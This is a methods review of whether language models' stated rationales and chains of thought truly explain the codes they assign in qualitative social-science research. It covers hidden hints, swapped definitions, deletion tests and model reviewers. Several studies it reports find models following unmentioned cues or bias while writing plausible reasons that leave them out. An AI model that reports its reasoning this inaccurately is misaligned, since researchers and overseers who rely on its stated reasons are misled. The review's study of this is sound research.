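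### How an unmentioned cue can work

On one account, a hint that never appears in the reasoning can still change it by slightly influencing each step. At every sentence, the model could bring up several facts or draw several conclusions, and the hint makes those that favour the hinted answer somewhat more likely. For example, a supporting sentence might have a 5 percent chance of appearing without the hint and a 10 percent chance with it. No single step looks odd, but the small effects add up over thirty sentences.

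An experiment with a small model derived from DeepSeek R1 supports this. The researchers collected chains of thought in which the model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and counted how often it gave the hinted answer. It generally did so more often when they copied more sentences. If the model had settled on the hinted answer at the start and used the reasoning only to justify it, the copied sentences should have made little difference.

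The same account could explain why models don't mention the hint. Models write sentences that help them reach an answer, such as an intermediate result or a fact they need later. Mentioning the hint usually doesn't help, so a model may leave it out even if it has no tendency to conceal it. This explanation would also weaken Mehta's conclusion that models omit hints deliberately.

Nudged reasoning is hard to spot by reading it. In informal tests, the researchers asked other models to find the flaw in such reasoning. Weaker models found none. Even leading models often accepted the argument, although they could easily answer the question correctly on their own.

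Job applications gave similar results. A candidate's gender or ethnicity affected how often a model wrote that the candidate was too senior for the role, and whether it then added that seniority could be an advantage. Each assessment looks like an ordinary argument about experience, so a reader can detect the bias only by comparing how often each argument appears across many assessments.

Nudging could also produce the earlier invented case, in which the word "outspoken" led a model to describe Pruitt's signatures as political action instead of help for her library. A colleague could judge whether that description justifies the code under the codebook. But the rationale wouldn't show that the passage also supported a different code, or that the model chose between the two because of a word the codebook excludes.

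## Do models apply the definitions and passages they cite?

A model that codes Joan Pruitt as an activist would typically explain that she is collecting signatures against a library closure, which meets the codebook's definition. This explanation implies that the model applied the definition, and that it did so because of the signatures. Either claim can be false even if the code is correct and the model quotes the definition and the passage accurately.

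The claim about the definition is harder to test, because a model already has a general idea of what an activist is. It could code Pruitt from that idea and then copy the definition into its rationale. The code would be the same as long as the codebook agrees with ordinary usage, but codebooks often depart from it on purpose. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) gives the example of two projects that record protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium excludes labour strikes from its definition of a protest, while the CAMEO scheme includes them. A model that relied on its own idea of a protest would produce the same data for both.

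### Swapping the definitions

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated the influence of a code's definition from that of its name by giving models codebooks in which the two conflict. Suppose a codebook defines "march" as a crowd moving along a route and "rally" as a crowd gathering in one place to support a cause, and the researchers swap the definitions. Given a report about 300 people who walked from a park to the city hall, a model that follows the codebook will answer "rally", while one that uses the words' usual meanings will answer "march".

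The audit moved every definition to a different code. Let $\ell_j$ be the name of code $j$ and $d_j$ its definition. A rearrangement $\pi$ attaches $d_j$ to the name $\ell_{\pi(j)}$, where $\pi(j) \neq j$ for every code. If human coders gave a text the code $\ell_j$, a model's answer of $\ell_{\pi(j)}$ matches the rearranged definitions, while an answer of $\ell_j$ matches the original ones.

Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, coded 1,000 texts from each of three datasets under ten rearrangements. On average, its answers fell into these groups:

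| Texts | Matched the supplied definition | Kept the original mapping | Another code | No valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Reports of political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentences from party platforms | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

The three codebooks had 8, 12 and 49 codes, so a model that picked codes at random would match the supplied definition about 12.5, 8.3 and 2 percent of the time. Mistral-7B's match rates were close to these in all three cases. The swapped definitions still seem to have affected its choices, because on the reports of political violence it kept the original mapping far less often than expected from its accuracy with the intact codebook.

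Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times as large, did somewhat better in a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement. Its answers matched the supplied definition for 24.5 percent of the protest reports, 24.5 percent of the reports of violence and none of the sentences from party platforms. They matched the original mapping more often on all three datasets (57, 45 and 49.5 percent, respectively).

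Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, training them further on texts that people had coded. Both models then agreed more with the human codes on all three datasets. But when the researchers swapped the definitions, the fine-tuned models kept the original mapping more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They matched the supplied definitions less often on the protest reports, and they did so clearly more often in only one of the six cases, by 2 points. The training texts came with their original codes, so the models could improve without making more use of the definitions. A rise in kappa after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to apply the codebook.

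The models could use a familiar name in a new sense if they saw examples of it. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave the model coded examples similar to the text it had to code. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases of a code or applies it wrongly. When they swapped the definitions but kept the original codes on the examples, Mistral-7B's F1 against the swapped definitions was at most 0.025. When they changed the codes on the examples to match the swapped definitions, its F1 was between 0.485 and 0.704.

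Examples also raise accuracy with an ordinary codebook, but on two of the three datasets, simply choosing the most common code among the examples achieved 74 to 93 percent of Mistral-7B's improvement. So when a prompt contains coded examples, the model may take a code largely from them but cite the code's definition in its rationale.

This audit covers only open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The models returned only a code, so the audit can't show what their rationales would have cited. The swap is also unnatural. A person given a codebook that defined a rally as a march might assume it was a mistake and keep using the words as usual.

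### Smaller changes to the codebook

Halterman and Keith tested models on less drastic changes, using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. They first copied definitions word for word from the codebook and asked four models, each with 7 to 12 billion weights, which code each definition belonged to. Three did well, so those three could at least find a definition in the prompt.

In a harder test, the researchers add an arbitrary exception to a codebook entry, so that the category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also add a sentence supporting elephants to a text that belongs in the category, then try each version of the entry with each version of the text. The model should drop the code only when the entry contains the exception and the text mentions elephants. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models tested this way, did poorly. This is more worrying than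 a failure on swapped definitions because real codebooks contain many exceptions. The entry for "Activist", for example, makes an exception for people who merely have a reputation for strong opinions.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook to see how this affected Mistral-7B's performance. Its F1 was 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the names of the codes, and 0.20 with the names and their one-sentence definitions. The full codebook helped, but adding only the definitions to the names seems to have lowered the score. The test covered one model and one codebook, and Halterman and Keith caution against generalising from it.

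Models respond more predictably to changes that a researcher might make in practice. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, decide whether online comments were toxic or hateful. They replaced each dataset's own definition with definitions of related concepts. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar characteristic, lowered the share of comments the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions raised it by 9 to 13 points. These shifts show that the models used the definitions to some extent.

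Accuracy did not reliably show which definition a model had used. The models were right 80.3 percent of the time with only the name of the category, 82.0 percent with the correct definition, and 82.6 percent with one of the wrong definitions. Their confidence did not show this either, since it averaged between 85 and 91 percent whichever definition they received.

Casanova and colleagues also found that adding definitions or examples corrected only 34.8 percent of the errors a model made when it coded comments from the category's name alone. Models tended to be more accurate when their explanation of the concept resembled the dataset's definition (a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets). So a model may appear to apply a codebook well partly because the codebook matches what the model learned in training.

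Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* after swapping and altering definitions in several datasets. They describe models' use of supplied definitions as "neither guaranteed nor consistent", and found that definitions helped more in specialised tasks than in general ones.

### Models that reason first, and stronger models

A model might follow the definitions more closely if it writes out its reasons before giving a code. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models read news reports and chose one of 15 codes, such as "threaten" or "protest", for what one political actor had done to another. When the codes' definitions were swapped, the models' average F1 was 0.081 if they answered directly and 0.152 if they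 reasoned step by step first, so even with reasoning they rarely gave the code that matched the swapped definitions.

Two features of the prompts may have kept these scores low. The swapped codebook contradicted itself because its instructions and examples still used some of the original names. Also, the model had to identify the actors and the main action, decide whether the action was verbal or physical and whether it was cooperative or hostile, and choose the best code, but no step included comparing the report with a definition. A prompt with that step might work better.

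The same models did much better when He and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. F1 was 0.519 without reasoning and 0.625 with it, compared with 0.152 for a prompt that contained examples but no definitions. Some of the definitions still mentioned original names, which may have helped a little. Even so, these models could evidently code from definitions when the names were uninformative, and they mostly failed when a familiar name suggested a different answer.

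Reversing the order of the codebook entries also changed the codes. In a set of 312 reports, 21.2 percent of the codes changed when the models answered directly and 25.6 percent when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, accuracy was almost the same in both orders, so checking accuracy alone would have missed these changes. A rationale for one of those codes might cite a definition correctly but not mention that its position in the codebook influenced the choice, much as other rationales leave out a hint.

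The evidence for stronger models is more encouraging but less direct. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, coding tasks from 14 published political science studies, with instructions to reason step by step. The recent models agreed with three human coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement both among people and between people and models.

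This suggests that capable models respond to how a rule is worded, so they may not fail the swap test as badly as Mistral-7B. But high agreement can't show that a model relied on the codebook when its general knowledge would have led to the same code. Nakamura and colleagues included one concept that models have probably seen little of in training, the treatment of climate change as a security threat, which is a harder test than "protest".

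### Deleting the cited passages

The claim about the passage is easier to test. In a deletion test, a researcher removes the sentences that a model cites as decisive and has it code the shortened text. If this changes the result more than removing other sentences of similar length does, the cited sentences probably mattered. Suppose the researcher deletes Pruitt's signatures and the model still codes her as an activist. That would cast doubt on a rationale that cites the signatures, although the model might now be relying on her membership of the tenants' association.

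Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran deletion tests on transcripts of mathematics lessons in American elementary schools. Nine open-weight language models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in 15-minute segments on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate prompt, each model picked the ten most influential sentences. The researchers deleted these one by one, and the model rated the segment again after each deletion.

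They compared the models' choices with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output by comparing outputs with and without that part. They didn't apply SHAP to the nine language models themselves. They applied it to eight much smaller models that they had trained to predict the ratings, and then ran the same deletion test on those. Here is the average drop in the rating per deleted sentence for three models of each kind:

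| Model | Who or what picked the sentences | Picked sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | The model | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | The model | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |

Deleting all ten sentences that each model chose lowered Qwen's rating by about 0.39 points on average and Mistral Small's by only 0.03. Qwen's chosen sentences therefore had some effect on its rating, but Mistral Small's had almost none. These averages may understate the effects, because deleting a sentence that shows poor feedback raises the rating, and rises and falls cancel out. The segments are also long, often well over a hundred sentences, so any ten sentences may have little effect.

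The language models and SHAP mostly chose different sentences. Their lists of ten had an average overlap of 0.085 (the number of shared sentences divided by the number of distinct sentences across both lists), so they typically shared one or two.

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the models' own choices. The deletion results don't show this very clearly, since the average drop per sentence across all the models was 0.018 for SHAP's choices and 0.017 for the language models'. The better evidence comes from exchanging the lists. Deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked highest often shifted a language model's rating noticeably, even though SHAP had analysed a different model. Deleting the language models' choices had little effect on the smaller models, but that is less surprising because SHAP was fitted to those models.

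The study is also only a partial test of rationales. The models picked their sentences in a separate request, not while explaining a rating as they gave it, and none rated more accurately than guessing the same rating every time. The result is a reason to test the sentences a model cites, especially in long documents, but it doesn't show that models usually cite the wrong ones.

Even a successful deletion test doesn't show that the model applied the definition. If deleting the signatures changes Pruitt's code, they mattered, but the model may have judged them by its own idea of an activist rather than by the codebook's.

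### How much a quoted definition proves

A model can quote a definition and misapply it in the same sentence. The supplement to a 2024 preprint of Halterman and Keith's paper includes an answer from Mistral-7B about an attack on an army post in Pakistan. The model chose the code "attack on state" and explained that the event fitted the definition of "an attack on Pakistani territory targeted at the state of Pakistan". The definition also requires the attackers to be the armed forces of another state. The explanation omits this condition, although it mentions that the attackers were the Taliban and not a state.

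In another answer, the model wrote that a gathering "fits the definition of a rally", although the human coders had chosen "demonstration". The first sentence of the news story contains the word "rally", and Halterman and Keith suspect that the model just matched the word. They picked these examples because they were bad, and the model is small and old. It also gave its explanations after the codes, so the explanations can't have caused the mistakes. A quotation is still useful because anyone with the codebook can look up the rest of the definition and see that "attack on state" is wrong. A researcher might also decide to make the missing condition more prominent.

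When the code is right, an accurate quotation shows that the model could find the definition and connect it to the passage, which helps in judging whether the code is justified. It doesn't show that the definition produced the code, since in a clear case like Pruitt's the name "Activist" alone would probably have been enough.

Quoting a codebook rule is better evidence that the model used it when the codebook and ordinary usage would lead to different codes. For example, a model might withhold "Activist" from a passage that describes a man only as an outspoken critic of the council, citing the rule that a reputation for strong opinions isn't enough. If the model consistently applies the code over repeated runs once the researcher removes that rule, then the rule affected the original decision and the model was right to cite it.

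## What can researchers do with the stated reasons?

A rationale can be useful even if nobody knows whether it is faithful. If it leads a researcher to a badly worded definition, the researcher can reword the definition and see whether the model codes better. Other uses do depend on faithfulness:

| Use of the stated reasons | What has to be true for it to work | Do the reasons have to be faithful? |
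|---|---|---|
| Making the model reason before it codes, to raise accuracy | The codes match the gold standard more often | No |
| Finding faults in the codebook | The revised codebook gives better codes on new passages | No |
| Having a person or a second model review the codes | The reviewer rejects wrong codes and keeps right ones | No |
| Reporting why the model chose a code | The reason given helped produce the code | Yes |
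| Showing that something, such as a patient's dialect, played no part | The reasons include everything that affected the code | Yes, and also complete |

A researcher needs only the codes and a gold standard to test whether stated reasons improve accuracy, the codebook or the review. Most research on stated reasons in coding runs this kind of test.

### The Du Bois study

Dunivin studied how the *New York Times* portrayed the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois between 1970 and 2023. GPT-4 decided whether each of nine codes applied to the 111 roughly paragraph-long passages in the gold standard. In some runs it had to justify each decision before making it, and in others it gave only the codes. Each prompt contained either one code or the whole codebook.

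Asking for a rationale raised mean kappa from 0.59 to 0.68 with one code per prompt, and from 0.46 to 0.60 with the whole codebook. These are the results with one code per prompt:

| Code | Applies when the passage | Two human coders | GPT-4, no rationale | GPT-4, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | describes Du Bois as a scholar | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Activist | refers to his activism | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
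| Monumental Memorialization | mentions something lasting that bears his name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Mention of Scholarly Work | mentions or quotes his academic work | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Social/Political Advocacy | contains activism, advocacy or social critique | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Coalition Building | describes his work with organisations | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Out of the Mouth of Academics | shows academics engaging with his legacy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
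| Out of the Mouth of Activists | shows activists engaging with his legacy | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Collective Synecdoche | lists him with others to represent a culture, era or ideology | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Gains varied widely around the average. "Out of the Mouth of Activists" improved the most but was still unusable, and kappa changed by 0.02 or less for three codes. Some of the bigger gains depend on very few passages. Only nine passages in the gold standard have the code "Coalition Building", and if GPT-4 had missed one more of them, its kappa for that code would have fallen from 0.60 to about 0.52.

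Dunivin gives the human coders' mean kappa as 0.78, although the nine values in the table average 0.76. Either figure makes GPT-4 look closer to people than it was, because the human coders were compared with each other before they settled their differences, while GPT-4 was compared with the settled codes. Wherever the two people disagreed about a yes-or-no code, the settled code matches one of them. On average, each person therefore disagreed with the settled codes half as often as with the other person, which would put their kappa on GPT-4's test at nearly 0.9. Dunivin's description of GPT-4 as "human-equivalent" is too generous.

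The comparison between prompts may also favour rationales slightly, because Dunivin had revised the definitions while reading rationales, which fitted the wording to a model that gives reasons. Still, the improvement appeared in both prompt formats, and the older GPT-3.5 also improved, though by less (from 0.29 to 0.34). These results are good evidence that asking for reasons helped these models code these passages, but they don't show that the reasons were accurate.

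### Repairing a codebook

Dunivin also used the rationales to revise definitions before the final run. When GPT-4 miscoded passages, Dunivin looked in its rationales for a recurring misreading, reworded the definition and ran the passages again. Some rewordings had no effect, and others fixed the problem passages but made GPT-4 miscode ones it had previously coded correctly.

One code, originally titled "Academic Repute", applied when a member of an academic organisation engaged with Du Bois's work. The human coders had no trouble with it, but GPT-4's rationales were repeatedly about Du Bois's academic reputation. Dunivin rewrote the definition many times without success, then changed the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics", which helped even with the old definition.

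The published totals and agreement rates are detailed enough to work out what happened to the 30 passages that should have had the code and the 81 that shouldn't:

| | Original title and definition | Final title and definition |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that GPT-4 gave the code | 45 | 28 |
| Correctly coded | 27 | 21 |
| Wrongly coded | 18 | 7 |
| Missed | 3 | 9 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

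The repair removed 11 wrong codes and added 6 misses, so F1 didn't change and kappa hardly did. *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (Dunivin, 2024), the preprint of the study, calls the effect of the new title dramatic. The 2025 article drops that word and says that the change reduced systematic error, which is a fair description. A study that counted how often academics invoked Du Bois would have reported 41 percent of passages with the original wording and 25 percent with the final wording. The true figure was 27 percent. The total improved so much partly because the remaining errors cancel out, so the individual codes should be trusted less than the total.

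None of this requires the rationales to have been faithful. GPT-4 may have misread the title, or it may have reacted to any mention of scholarship and then written a reason that suited the title. Dunivin could find out whether the title mattered by changing it and running the passages again, much as a paired edit tests a word in a passage. If the rationales had been misleading, the new title would have made no difference, and Dunivin would have wasted one run.

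A successful rerun shows that the revision works, but not always that the diagnosis was right. Dunivin changed both the code's title and its definition, and the published scores don't show the effect of each change separately. The final definition also extends the code to activist organisations that name a professorship after Du Bois, where "activist" is presumably a slip for "academic". To test a particular diagnosis, a researcher has to change one thing at a time.

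Two other codes show how much the results of a repair can vary. With the original definition of "Activist", GPT-4 found 9 of the 23 passages, and with the final one it found 20. Kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.81, and about a quarter of that rise came from adding an instruction to count activism "clearly implied through context". After the revisions to "Out of the Mouth of Activists", GPT-4 wrongly applied the code to 3 passages instead of 16, but it also found only 3 of the 11 passages the researcher wanted, down from 5. Kappa still rose, from 0.21 to 0.30.

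This method can only find problems that appear in the rationales. It also tends to miss misreadings that still produce the right code, because the search starts from miscoded passages.

The final scores are probably somewhat higher than GPT-4 would have achieved on new passages. The article says that Dunivin revised the definitions by checking GPT-4's codes against the gold standard, the same 111 passages used for the final scores. It recommends splitting a gold standard into one part for revision and another for scoring, but only as a possible safeguard. The preprint, however, mentions a training set for revising the definitions and describes the gold standard as "hidden from the LLM at all stages of development".

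A prompt can score much higher on the passages used to revise it than on new ones. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, refined their instructions for GPT-4.1 on five interviews with mathematics teachers, where the chosen prompt reached a kappa of 0.74. On 60 new interviews, the refined instructions reached between 0.49 and 0.61, depending on the other settings. Chance may explain part of the drop because five interviews is a small sample, but the small sample is also a reason not to report the score from the passages used for revision.

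### Do reasons still improve the codes?

Dunivin ran the study in January 2024 with a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old. More recent results are mixed. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (2026), McLaren, Cross and colleagues had six open-weight models code four sets of political texts, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The researchers fixed the codebooks and prompts in advance, so they couldn't tune them to favour either condition. Averaged over the models, the instruction had almost no effect on F1.

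That average combines gains and losses. Llama 3.1 improved from 0.57 to 0.64 at coding how close or distant the effects of climate change seemed in speeches to the European Parliament. DeepSeek R1 fell from 0.71 to 0.47 on a simpler task, deciding whether newspaper articles were positive or negative about the American economy. GPT OSS improved on average but got worse at rating how much speakers approved of a proposal.

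Three of the six models, including DeepSeek R1, are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought even under the ordinary prompt, so for them the experiment doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. McLaren and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning may have made DeepSeek R1 change judgements that were right at first. But they also report that its responses became much shorter overall when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. If its responses to the newspaper articles also became shorter, the model may have done worse because it reasoned less.

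Tang and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning depended on the rest of the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored each teacher's grasp of four mathematical ideas as 0, 1 or 2. In one condition it saw only the instructions and some coded examples. In the other it also had to find the relevant text, compare it with the definition, judge how strong the evidence was and then choose a score. Here is the kappa with the human coders on the 60 new interviews:

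| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Refined instructions | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Reasoning helped only after the researchers had clarified the instructions, possibly because a model with vague instructions reasons carefully from a wrong idea of the code. The benefit also varied by topic. With the refined instructions, reasoning raised kappa for "quantity" from 0.24 to 0.39 but did not improve it for "covariance", which concerns how two quantities change together. Tang and colleagues tested one model on one set of interviews and report no significance tests, so the drop with the initial instructions may be noise.

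These studies don't show that asking a model for reasons generally improves its coding. McLaren and colleagues advise against routine step-by-step prompts, and their results justify that advice. Asking for reasons can also make the codes worse, so a team that wants rationales for some other purpose should compare the codes it gets with and without them on its own material.

### A second model as reviewer

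A model can also use the reasons to check codes that another model has assigned. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, using 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees open-source software projects. In the emails, members discuss whether a project should graduate from its probationary period. GPT-4o applied six codes for the considerations members raised, such as "Mentor Engagement", and gave a short rationale for each code it applied.

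In testing, the model reached an F1 between 0.74 and 1.00. One of the researchers then checked 60 emails per code that the model had coded as positive in the full collection, and found that 8 to 53 percent were wrong, depending on the code. The error rate was highest for "Mentor Engagement", which the model applied to emails that merely mentioned a mentor, although the definition required a judgement about the mentoring. The model also often coded an argument about a criterion, such as whether a rule existed, as if the writer were using the criterion to evaluate the project.

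For the four codes with the most errors, the team sent each positive decision back to GPT-4o in a separate request, along with the email, the code's definition and the first rationale. The prompt described both kinds of mistake and instructed the model to reject a code only if none of the reasons held up. On the 60 checked emails for "Mentor Engagement", the published rates imply that this second check removed 27 of the 32 wrong codes but also 7 of the 28 right ones. For "Policy Compliance", it removed no right codes but left in 5 of the 12 wrong ones.

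The overall effect looks substantial. The estimated F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for "Mentor Engagement", from 0.52 to 0.69 for "Technical and Market", and by about 0.05 for the other two codes. The review also took fairly little work, because the first model had applied each code to only about 15 percent of the emails on average.

Some of this improvement may not carry over to other emails. The researchers estimated F1 from 150 randomly chosen emails, but the first model had applied "Mentor Engagement" to only seven, so they added codes they had checked by hand. These apparently include the ones they studied when writing the reviewer's instructions. They also scored both stages by a stricter rule about arguments over criteria, but had explained that rule only to the reviewer. This difference can't explain much of the gain on "Mentor Engagement", where nearly all the errors were misreadings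 of the definition, but it matters more for "Policy Compliance".

It is also unclear how much the rationales contributed, because the study doesn't compare this reviewer with one that received the email and the same warnings but no rationale. The warnings may account for most of the result.

This kind of review tests whether the reasons justify the code, and a faithful rationale can fail that test. If the first model had truthfully said that it coded Joan Pruitt as an activist only because of the word "outspoken", which the codebook rules out as a ground, a reviewer that considered only the stated reason would reject a correct code. The plausible but false rationale about her tenants' association would probably pass. A team that uses such a reviewer should ask the first model for every ground in the passage that supports the code, whether or not it affected the decision. The reviewer can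 then judge the code more reliably, although the rationale is still no better as a record of how the model decided.

### Model coders that argue

Kim and Mitchell's study used two copies of GPT-4o-mini as coders. The copies debated each coding conflict for up to three rounds and, if they agreed, wrote a rule for similar cases. Both then coded everything again with the discussions and new rules in their prompts.

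The two copies agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.85 for every code, but their F1 against the human codes averaged only 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. High agreement between two human coders is reassuring partly because they may make different mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same ones, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

Disagreement was more informative. Average accuracy was 0.60 on passages where the copies gave different codes or at least one couldn't decide, so researchers with limited time could check these first. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar use for repeated runs, and neither method requires researchers to believe the stated reasons. They had GPT-4.1 code each interview ten times and took the most common score. This raised kappa only a little, but the split in the votes shows which decisions are unstable.

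Kim and Mitchell also found that the second round of coding was more accurate for codes with longer debates, and for codes where fewer debates ended in agreement. More surprisingly, it was also more accurate for codes where the debates had settled fewer conflicts correctly. They conclude that arguing over borderline cases clarifies what a code covers, even if the models never agree.

That may be right, but these correlations across codes have another possible explanation. If a code is easy to apply, the few passages that still cause disagreement are likely to be the hardest ones. Debates about them would be long and often end badly, while accuracy on the other passages stayed high. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to vary debate length within a single code.

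Researchers can also use the transcripts more simply, to find gaps in the codebook. In one debate, two copies of the model disagreed over whether "what about negative harmony" was a real question or a rhetorical prompt for discussion. Each mostly repeated its position, but the exchange shows that the codebook needs a rule for such phrases. A researcher can write that rule, which human coders will also need, without knowing why either copy chose its code.

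### Can readers judge the reasons?

A person who reviews a model's codes may be persuaded by reasons that should have raised doubts. Models can produce convincing justifications for wrong codes, and raters in Jeldtoft and Yousef's small study preferred a model's justifications to those of researchers. A coder who compares their own decision with the model's may switch to the model's code only because it was well explained.

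A coder who changes a label after reading the model's reasons may be right to do so. Dunivin and colleagues point out that tired coders overlook things in long texts, and that a model's reading can expose errors in the gold standard. But the corrected gold standard looks the same whether the coder noticed something new in the text or gave in to a good argument. If the team then scores the model against it, the model's score can rise simply because its argument was persuasive.

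When Dunivin and colleagues did their own check of the emails, they used the rationales to find the relevant lines and classify the errors, but judged each code from the email alone. They accept that the model's framing may still have influenced the checker. To measure that influence, researchers would need to have two groups of coders review the same codes, some of them wrong, and show the rationales to only one group. If the rationales help, that group should reject more of the wrong codes without rejecting more of the right ones. If it accepts more codes of both kinds, the rationales make coders more likely to agree with the model without helping them tell right codes from wrong ones.

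Even a careful reader who judges every argument correctly may not be able to tell which parts of a model's reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can tell this from the text. They took chains of thought that small Qwen3 models had written for mathematics problems and cut them off after each step. From every cut, they let the model continue 50 times and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. If $\hat{V}_t$ is that share just before step $t$ and $\hat{V}_{t+1}$ the share just after it, then the effect of the step is

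$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{V}_t$$

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it had raised or lowered the probability by more than 0.1.

While solving a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect, although it looks as important as the second. The second led the model to find a sign error in those coordinates and raised the probability of its final answer, which was correct, from about 52 to 94 percent.

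Other models then rated how much each step had mattered. Du and colleagues scored these ratings on a scale where guessing scores about 0.02. Because their measurements contain noise, even perfect ratings would score only about 0.6. The best model without special training scored roughly a ninth of that. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 when the original answer was wrong, but at most 0.10 when it was right.

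That difference would be encouraging for codebook repair, which starts from wrong codes, but Du and colleagues suspect that some of it is spurious. Small models often produce a wrong answer abruptly at the end, and that step is easy to pick out. The judges in the study were models, not people, and the reasoning they judged was about mathematics.

By their measure, a step can be logically necessary and still have no effect, if the model would nearly always have written something equivalent. For a clear passage like Pruitt's, every sentence of the rationale might have a measured effect of zero, including the one about the signatures. The signatures in the passage could still be relevant to the code, even if writing about them didn't make that code any more likely.

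One of their experiments is closer to coding. A small reasoning model read 100 personal stories and judged whether the author was in the wrong. With an ordinary prompt, 58 percent of its responses contained at least one consequential step, meaning a step that measurably changed the answer the model was heading towards. When the prompt included a cue that favoured the author, the model gave the suggested answer 95 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of its responses contained such a step. The other 85 percent still included written-out reasoning.

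## How can a study check and report a model's stated reasoning?

A small team can use its own passages to test whether a model's rationales describe what produced its codes. The team needs a gold standard and a model it can query a few thousand times. The order of the steps matters because changing the model or prompt partway through makes the earlier results unreliable.

### Preparing the coding run

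The team chooses the model first because the model determines what the team can save. With a hosted reasoning model, the team may be able to test the rationales but not the chain of thought behind them. An open-weight model returns both.

The prompt should ask for the reason before the code, so that the reason can affect the code. However, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting the model to a single token when it assigns a single code, which prevents formatting errors but leaves no room for a reason.

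Next, the team chooses a model version and settings, including how much the model reasons, and keeps them the same throughout the study. Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the same two business plans 120 times with little reasoning and 120 times with a lot. The average score rose from 54.6 to 65.0 with more reasoning, so if a team changed this setting halfway through a study, the shift in scores could be mistaken for a change in the texts.

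Many studies also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. This reduces variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that tiny rounding differences in a graphics processor can lead to a different token, after which the rest of the text may differ too. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. The team should save every raw response, because it may never get the same one again.

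The team then measures agreement with human codes that it did not use to write the prompt. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10 to 20 percent of the gold standard to revise the prompt, 40 to 60 percent to compare a few finished prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 300 passages, that could be 45, 180 and 75. McLaren and colleagues suggest the simpler option of giving the model the human coders' codebook unchanged and skipping the revisions. Either way, the team has to compute the final score with the prompt that asks for reasons, since asking for them can change the codes.

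Finally, the team codes some passages again without changing anything. If 15 of 500 passages get a different decision on "Activist", the team has to allow for about that many changes by chance in any later test.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend much more repetition, with 20 runs of each of three to five prompt wordings on two models. That comes to 120 to 200 requests per passage, which a small team could manage only for a sample. They also suggest measuring variation at a temperature of about 1 and producing the final codes at 0. Reruns meant to check the reasoning should use the same settings as the final codes, because a code that varies at 1 may be stable at 0.

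### A worked paired-edit test

Suppose the team suspects that the name of the newspaper affects the code "Activist", although the codebook doesn't mention newspapers. It makes two versions of each of the 500 passages. One names a business daily as the source, the other names a campaigning weekly, and the rest of the text is identical. The model codes each version in a separate request, with these invented results:

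| | Weekly: "Activist" | Weekly: not "Activist" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily: "Activist" | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Daily: not "Activist" | 30 | 350 | 380 |
| Total | 140 | 360 | 500 |

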